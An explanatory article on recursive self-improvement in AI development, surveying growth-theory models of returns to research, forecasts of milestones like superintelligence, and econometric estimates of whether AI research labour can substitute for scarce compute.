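# Recursive self-improvement under limited compute, and forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

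## How AI can help build better AI, and where computing power enters

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. If each improvement makes the next one quicker, progress could compound until it produces superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work. But each improvement takes compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run experiments and run AI systems. A company can copy a program at almost no cost, but adding compute requires more chips and the money and electricity to run them. People disagree about how much this slows RSI and what it implies for when superintelligence will arrive.

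### Good's argument

The central argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

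It follows from the definition that the machine could design a better one, but not that it could do so quickly or cheaply, or that each improvement would be as large as the last. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and doubted that anyone would spend more than about 100 million pounds before seeing the machine work. Good still thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which was wrong. Good's guess about the design was much more accurate. It was a very large artificial neural network that learns partly from reward and punishment, which roughly describes what AI companies build now.

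### A successor, not a self-rewriting program

Today, AI usually contributes to better AI by helping to build its successor, in a loop that people in the industry often call a flywheel. Popular accounts of RSI often describe instead a program that quickly gets smarter by editing its own code. A training run sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a modern AI model. To get a much better model, a company changes the training recipe and runs it again. AI can help by writing the training code, preparing the data and testing ideas, and the new model then takes over this work from the old one.

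People use the term RSI in a strict and a loose sense. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay by two Anthropic staff members, it means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, "given enough compute". Fortune (2026), covering the essay in June, described technology that may soon improve itself, which is closer to the popular picture. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that merely speeds up AI research. This loose sense suits gradual change, with full automation as its end point.

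### Once around the loop

Take an invented case. Someone suspects that a model would learn more from the same compute if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages.

Coming up with the idea and judging that it should be tested before others is purely labour. Researchers call this skill research taste. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a small forecasting group, the term covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. A human uses almost no compute at this stage, while an AI system uses whatever compute it needs to run.

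Then someone writes the code for a filter to find the duplicates and integrates it into the existing data system. This too takes mostly labour, with a little compute for short trial runs.

The experiment itself, by contrast, is mostly computation, though someone has to launch the runs and watch for crashes. The researcher trains two small models on equal compute, one with the filter and one without, and compares them. Because a gain in a small model can vanish in a large one, the researcher repeats the comparison at one or two larger scales. Experiment compute is the part of a company's compute used for such tests, rather than for final training runs or serving customers.

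Interpreting the results again takes labour, for example to work out whether the difference was noise or whether the filter removed something useful along with the duplicates. A mistake here can waste the next round of experiments, which builds on that interpretation.

If the filter passes, it goes into the recipe for the next model along with many other changes, and the company starts its largest training runs. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next piece of an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL uses compute both to generate the attempts and to learn from them. Throughout training, engineers keep thousands of chips working together, but their work can't substitute for the chips.

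Finally, the company uses the new model to do research. The company's supply of chips limits how many copies it can run, and each copy uses chips that could otherwise serve a paying customer or run an experiment.

AI development uses compute for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers, all from the same stock of chips. If a company doubles its number of AI researchers without buying more chips, it has more ideas to test but less compute for testing them. For this reason, the AI Futures Project includes a compute budget in its definitions of automated staff. For example, an AI counts as having automated a company's coding only if it can do so on 5% of the company's compute.

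As AI takes over research labour, the bottleneck shifts to compute. Anthropic describes writing code and running experiments as work that now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose one turn of the loop takes ten weeks, four for thinking and coding and six for waiting on chips. AI that cut the four weeks to nothing would make the loop only about 1.7 times as fast. But a better researcher may also shorten the six weeks, by finding an experiment that answers the same question with less compute or by stopping a doomed one early. Forecasts of RSI differ in how readily they assume labour can substitute for scarce compute, and this is one of the main points of disagreement between them.

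### Software progress and effective compute

The duplicate filter is an example of software progress, which is improvement from better algorithms, data and training methods with compute held fixed. Effective compute combines hardware and software in one measure. It is the compute a company uses, multiplied by the efficiency it has gained from software progress. If a company trains its next model on 4 times as many chips for the same length of time, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods on 12 times the old compute. Effective compute would have tripled even if the company had bought no new chips, which is why RSI could continue with a fixed stock of hardware.

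This measure is less solid than it looks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that "3 times as efficient" means a model reaches equal capability on a third of the training compute, so someone first has to choose a test of capability. A new method might save two-thirds of the compute on programming and none on translation. They also increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do.

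### Three loops with different delays

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the ways of using a finished model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them.
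- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, down to mining the raw materials.

Forethought put the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time it took to train a leading model, though a company can improve a finished model faster than that. New chip designs take many months to reach production, and new factories take years. The generation time is the time one complete turn of a loop takes, from having a better AI to having its successor. It matters because a better recipe has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Lifland and colleagues added this retraining step to their forecasting model only in August 2026, which made very fast accelerations less likely in its forecasts.

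Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies own the data and workflows. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and chip production needs capable robots. A software intelligence explosion would occur if the software loop alone produced accelerating progress while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. The chip loops could ease the compute limit, but more slowly.

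### Yardsticks for progress

To tell whether the loop is speeding anything up, researchers need a measure of how good AI is. Three recur in the forecasts.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to a model and works out the length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon will fail half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and may finish the others in twenty minutes. The unit is easy to understand, but long tasks are expensive to build and time, and Lifland and colleagues doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to complete automation of coding.

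The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can compare models that no single benchmark would separate. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. In the model of Lifland and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, so a gain in points can be converted into a multiple of compute.

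Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one that has only been pretrained, predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight equally likely words. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so this change lowers it from 3 bits to 2. Companies can measure loss precisely during training, but two losses are comparable only on the same text, and loss does not show which jobs the model can do or what RL will later add.

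### Milestones, and why the date depends on them

Forecasters also need end points. The AI Futures Project uses an ordered series of them, each with a plain definition and a stricter test. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the plain definition of the lowest end point, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the plain definition of the next. The tests come from the group's 2025 model.

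| Milestone | Plain definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI alone, on 5% of the company's compute, matches the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer it, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | An AC that also has the research taste of the company's best researcher, on 1% of its compute |
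| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could automate 95% of US remote jobs, given three months and a large technology company's resources |
| Superintelligence | Far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive work | In those jobs, exceeds the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

The AC milestone compares AI without people to people without AI. Human programmers may still be useful once it is reached, because a mixed team might beat both. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives these conditions separate names. A field reaches adequacy when AI alone can make any progress, however slow. It reaches parity when removing the AI would hurt more than removing the people, which for coding is the AC milestone. It reaches supremacy when removing the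 people would increase output, as it would in chess. An AI that trains its own successor without help might have reached only adequacy, and a company could still be much better off with its human staff.

These distinctions affect forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. When someone expects powerful AI within a few years, Cotra writes, a change of definition can "double or triple" their median forecast, the time by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all considered SAR likely to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, but on the same evidence gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

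The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate all occupations. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so it is hard to attribute the 69-year gap to the second milestone being more difficult. A forecast of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition) or of "AI that builds itself" is therefore little help in predicting superintelligence unless the forecaster specifies what would count as reaching that milestone.

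There are several kinds of evidence on RSI. Growth theory describes the conditions under which the loop speeds up or fades, and econometric studies use past data to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. Data on chips, electricity and spending help to estimate how fast compute can grow, while training curves show what companies have gained from it so far. In controlled tests, researchers give AI systems and people the same research problems. Company records cover real research work, but the measurements are looser and the companies have a stake in the results. Forecasting models turn such trends into predicted dates. Expert judgement, from surveys, prediction markets and individual forecasters' published views, can include considerations that the models omit, but outsiders often cannot check the reasoning behind it.

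## Growth theory: when the loop speeds up and when it fades

Most mathematical models of RSI come from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research raises the level of technology in an economy, and several groups have since applied it to AI. In the equation, one ratio determines whether AI progress speeds up on a fixed stock of chips. Existing data are not enough to tell whether that ratio is above or below the threshold for a speed-up.

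### Jones's equation

In the equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, and the exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. But λ is usually lower, because people who work at the same time repeat some of each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

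The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Its effect is clearest in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ / A^β

If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise technology (A) by the same percentage every year. With β above 0, their yearly percentage gain shrinks as A rises, and at β = 1 it halves each time A doubles. Jones argued that growth had stayed steady because the population had also grown exponentially, supplying ever more researchers.

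### Replacing the researchers with AI

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour a company gets from each unit of compute. Once AI does all the research, total labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software supplies more labour, which raises the growth rate by a factor of A^λ, but it also leaves harder problems to solve, which lowers the rate by a factor of A^β. Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

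The ratio r, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above one, the loop speeds up, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is below one, the loop fades. Efficiency keeps rising, indefinitely in the equation, but by a smaller percentage each year.

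In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford University researcher Toby Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ otherwise. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. The published estimates of r are estimates of the ratio.

This simple version has labour as its only input, but experiments also need compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that if labour cannot make up for a shortage of compute, the loop will fade even while AI labour multiplies.

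### Ten doublings

Small differences in r compound quickly. If λ = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3T |
| 1 | 1 | 10T |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5T |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. If the first takes a month, all ten take about six months at r = 1.2 and about four and a half years at r = 0.7, where the tenth alone takes over 14 months. At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so fast that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 9.2 months. On a graph, efficiency would climb towards a vertical line at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity, or a vertical asymptote.

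r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how sharply it speeds up or slows down. When more effort is duplicated, λ is lower and r matters less. For λ below 1, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At λ = 0.3, ten doublings take 8.6T if r is 1.2 and 15.4T if r is 0.7, where T is the length of the first doubling. For a given r, a lower λ also means a lower β, so extra labour speeds up progress less, but harder problems also slow it down less.

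### Estimates of r

In Jones's equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at r times that rate. A researcher can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of some measure of software efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it, but good data on both are rare.

The best evidence comes from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho that used the records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much playing strength each change adds, and the researchers converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time. They measured effort by the number of tests run on volunteers' proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is just over one standard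 error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could easily be above it. The number of tests also partly reflects compute, so this figure is not a clean estimate of the return to labour.

Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. For each field, it compared a single data point, the average rate of improvement over several years, with growth in the number of authors publishing on the subject. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly above 1. Epoch AI gave more weight to the chess result because its data were better. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, close to the level at which automating it would make progress accelerate.

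The most detailed estimate for AI itself starts from the computer vision figure. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that returns to AI software research might be high enough for a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden began with r = 1.4 and adjusted it five times:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
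|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, add further gains | 4 |
| Past research had ever more experiment compute, which a fixed stock of chips would not provide | 3 |
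| Past researchers could also pick easy ideas that only work at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by about 2030 as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the initial one only because large corrections happen to cancel. The first adjustment, which doubles r, depends on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how many doublings in the number of copies of an AI would be as useful as doubling the effective compute used to train it. Small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity about 2.5. Without this adjustment, the final r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The hardware correction comes from a discrepancy between two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, holding performance fixed, found 16 months. Without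 this correction, the final r would be about 2.1.

Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave progress about a 60% chance of accelerating, at least initially. In an appendix, they counted only gains in the efficiency of running AI, so that they did not have to convert capability gains into an equivalent number of copies. This gave an r between 1 and 2, which is probably still above the threshold for acceleration, but not by much.

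An estimate closer to current practice is lower. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses growth figures for an AI lab. Software grew at a rate of about 1.1 and labour at about 0.85, which would put r at roughly 1.3 if labour alone drove progress. But compute grew even faster, at about 1.3. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of progress, the return to labour alone is about a third of that estimate, well below 1. The post proposes replacing such calculations with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much of the apparent software progress comes from better data.

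More years of the same data would not narrow the range much, because staff, compute and data have all grown together at AI companies. It is therefore hard to tell from the record what researchers would have achieved with more colleagues but no more chips, which is the situation in a software intelligence explosion.

### How quick and how big

Even if r starts above 1, how much progress follows depends on how fast the loop is moving when AI takes over the research and on how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate this. It starts when a company first uses AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company has no more compute than before and does not pause for safety checks.

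The calculation then repeats a simple cycle. Software efficiency doubles, the current value of r determines how long the next doubling takes, and r falls by a fixed amount. The size of this fall is such that r reaches zero when software reaches its assumed ceiling. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random draws for four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
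| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The gain from parallel labour corresponds to λ in the ten-doublings example. It combines the effect of duplicated effort with the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiment compute.

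Thirty systems per person at thirty times the speed is 900 times as much labour, but in Davidson and Houlden's equations it speeds up software progress only about 15 times. The extra copies contribute a factor of about 2.8 and the faster thinking a factor of about 5.5. Five AI researchers whom Davidson and Houlden cite gave estimates that imply a speed-up of 10 when asked for a single figure, and 28 when asked about each source of gain separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 for the initial speed-up, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

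The ceiling on software efficiency is even more uncertain. There must be one, because expert-level thinking requires some minimum amount of computing power. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimated the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI with the human brain. They assumed that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28. AI could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They allowed for this gap to be anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 times.

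Davidson and Houlden added another four to ten factors of ten because human learning is far from ideal. People die before using all the data their brains could learn from, and they spend much of their lives on things irrelevant to AI research. Better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300. Brains also have physical constraints that computers lack, such as slow signals and connections that adjust only to their immediate surroundings. The upper estimates for these gains multiply to fourteen factors of ten, which Davidson and Houlden cut to ten in case they had counted some gains twice. They acknowledge that the resulting ceiling is mostly guesswork. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI measured was a factor of 100 over three years, for models like GPT-2.

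To express the results in familiar units, Davidson and Houlden compared them with overall AI progress in recent years, about half of which they attributed to software and half to compute:

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The simulation suggests that, after full automation, three years of AI progress in a single year is more likely than not. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and three more separated ChatGPT from o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. A jump of 30 years would need thirty factors of ten, so Davidson and Houlden thought it would take a fundamentally new kind of AI.

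However, the 60% figure is only weak evidence that the loop feeds on itself, because a company whose software progress runs 8 times as fast as before makes four years of overall progress in one year even if r is exactly 1 and nothing accelerates. At the median values, r also falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, or just under two orders of magnitude. A typical run of the simulation therefore starts with a large jump in speed, accelerates modestly and then slows down over a long period. Acceleration matters most for the 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year, which requires both high returns and a distant ceiling.

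Davidson and Houlden tested their results by varying the set-up. When AI sped up research gradually over five years, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32%, probably because that version started with a higher r and more room for improvement. Holding compute constant makes the estimates conservative, since a company would surely keep buying chips.

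Other assumptions may be too generous. The simulation assumes that each doubling of effective compute will improve AI as much as it has in the past, even if good training data becomes scarce. Companies now improve their data by paying experts for examples or by building tasks around software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce data better than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this will slow the loop without stopping it, because RL can already produce data of superhuman quality.

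### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the Jones-type model without a ceiling, acceleration always leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity such as efficiency to become infinite on some date, but the asymptote matters because it implies that progress gets faster and faster until some unmodelled limit stops it. Ord set out to find what produces the asymptote.

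The outcome depends partly on the shape of the equation. Jones's equation raises A to a power, and any power above 1 gives an asymptote. Ord considers a slightly weaker feedback, dA/dt = A·log A. The growth rate then rises without limit, so A grows faster than exponentially but does not become infinite in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the total number of researchers grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, despite popularising the word "singularity", preferred this version because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and Ord would have treated them as a curiosity if not for the delays in the loop.

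Jones's equation is continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, an improved recipe only helps once it has gone into a working AI system, so the gains come in steps. Suppose that each turn of the loop takes three months and raises A by A², with A starting at 1. A is 2 after one turn, then 6, then 42, and 1,806 after a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite on every date. In the continuous version, A becomes infinite after three months.

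No amount of improvement per turn can change this, because a fixed generation time allows only a finite number of turns before any given date. Ord proves that an asymptote requires two things. The generation times of all future turns must add up to a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The improvements must also add up to infinity, but each one can be small. For example, there is an asymptote if every turn takes half as long as the last and adds only 1 to A, but there is none if the nth turn takes 1/n years, even if each turn multiplies A by 2^A.

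Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop of the first kind in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new computers, they think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. They would complete infinitely many doublings in four years because the delays keep shrinking, even though each turn still only doubles the speed.

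Accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence for an asymptote. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, then after t months it would be about e^(0.05t²) times its starting level, which is finite at every date.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they approach a minimum and each turn of the loop multiplies A by a constant factor, progress would start out exponential, driven by humans, and become faster than exponential while automation shortened the loop. It would then return to exponential growth at a much higher rate, and finally level off near some limit to intelligence or efficiency. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and RL.

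### Training runs that last months

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines the objection that months of retraining would stop progress from accelerating. Davidson's main reply is that training runs can become shorter.

When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in about half the time. In Davidson's median case, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress runs twice as fast. A sixth doubling, used to halve the training time, lets the whole loop run twice as fast, so retraining would delay the acceleration by only about 20%. Retraining matters more in the most extreme scenarios, where a single doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace and retraining would make it two.

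This reply is strongest if automation is gradual, so that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the work. Davidson also modelled a sudden transition, in which software efficiency initially doubles about once a month but training still takes 100 days. In one typical case, retraining postponed the asymptote from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if training runs initially took 30 days. When Davidson and Houlden later added gradually shortening runs to their simulation, the probabilities hardly changed.

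Ord's theorem requires generation times to keep shrinking for there to be an asymptote. Repeatedly halving the training time would shrink them, but it can't continue forever. Going from 100 days to one day takes fewer than seven halvings and uses up a hundredfold gain in efficiency that could have made the model smarter. Shorter runs also require the company to spread each run efficiently across its chips. If that becomes impossible, Davidson writes, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

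Another reply is that some improvements need no retraining. A company can give an existing model better prompts and tools, fine-tune it, or run it more cheaply by storing its weights with less precision. These loops are fast, and some take only seconds. But Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. An AI that keeps redesigning the software around itself might make some gains, but seems very unlikely to go on improving indefinitely.

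Davidson and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Retraining need not prevent acceleration while training times are still falling, and the acceleration probably ends when they stop. But the loop could still be extremely fast by then. If each turn took a week and doubled efficiency, a year would bring 52 doublings, or nearly sixteen orders of magnitude. That is almost all the improvement possible in Davidson and Houlden's most generous case. A minimum generation time rules out an asymptote, but it would make progress manageable only if the minimum were long or the gain per turn were small.

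### Measurements near the threshold

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a way for companies to check in real time whether they are approaching an intelligence explosion, using data they already record. They prove that if the growth rate of capability is at least proportional to capability raised to a power greater than 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time, and they give a formula for the latest date this could happen. Capability stays finite if the power is 1 or less and other conditions stay bounded. They suggest estimating the power from past performance and using limits on electricity and data transfer to show when a runaway is impossible.

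Ord's analysis shows a weakness in the first part of this proposal. The condition has to hold at every level of capability above some starting point, but a company can only measure returns at levels it has already reached. Returns above 1 this year may fall below 1 next year, as they do in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, and low returns now could later rise. Ord would count a high measured value as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. Physical limits are more informative because they apply at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

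Measurement error also makes prediction harder, because outcomes differ sharply on either side of r = 1 and most estimates for software are too imprecise to show which side the true value is on. Realistic improvements in the data are unlikely to narrow a range of 0.4 to 3.6 enough for a confident prediction.

### Efficiency and intelligence

In the basic model, A measures how much labour an AI system provides per unit of compute. If A goes up a thousandfold, a company gets a thousand times as many researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and points out that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

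The difference could work in either direction. An AI that can make its successor more efficient can also try to make it more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of the two, so in that sense the model gives a lower bound. But in some areas, even large efficiency gains may not add much intelligence. RL has worked best on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Where no such check exists, Ord thinks current methods might plateau even with unlimited compute.

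Davidson and Houlden try to include intelligence by counting a more capable model as equivalent to some number of extra copies of a weaker one. They illustrate the result with an example that draws on a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years' worth of progress would turn 30,000 expert-level AI systems, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. Each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the best expert's lead over a median one. The AI Futures Project sets its threshold for superintelligence at twice the best expert's lead, so these systems would exceed it, at least in AI research. But the conversion from efficiency to ability is a separate guess, and r provides no evidence for it.

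Measuring intelligence directly would not solve the problem, because intelligence has no natural scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for chess players. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so those odds have grown exponentially. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential can therefore depend on the units, although taking a logarithm cannot create or remove a true asymptote.

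Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. As an AI system's success rate on a set of tasks approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system could reliably complete the kind of tasks METR tests, however long they were. The system could still be worse than people at learning on the job or coming up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

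## Econometric evidence: can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

A company that had automated its research could run far more AI researchers than the thousands of humans that leading companies now employ. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as current models. But the AI researchers would have no more compute for experiments than the humans have today, so most of their ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson describes this compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

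The objection holds if research requires labour and compute in roughly fixed proportions, but not if extra researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution. The main attempt to estimate it for AI companies produced opposite results, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

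### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

The usual formula for this problem is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is effective research effort, which replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation. K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) is σ rewritten to simplify the algebra. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).

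With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the formula is equivalent to Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time thinking and half waiting for chips. Infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total time, so without more compute, research effort can never exceed twice its starting level.

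The ceiling can be higher even when research labour and compute are complements. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.83, research effort can still rise 32-fold. Similarly, Davidson finds that at this elasticity an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold, which would fit a decade of progress at the current pace into four months. Knowing that σ is below 1 is therefore not enough to judge how serious the bottleneck is.

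The threshold of 1 matters more for whether acceleration can continue indefinitely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out the conditions for a company with fixed compute and AI that can fully replace its researchers. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so r must be above 2 when labour and compute have equal weights. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and the loop can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI.

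### Wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper. How far it shifts depends on how well that input can replace the other:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

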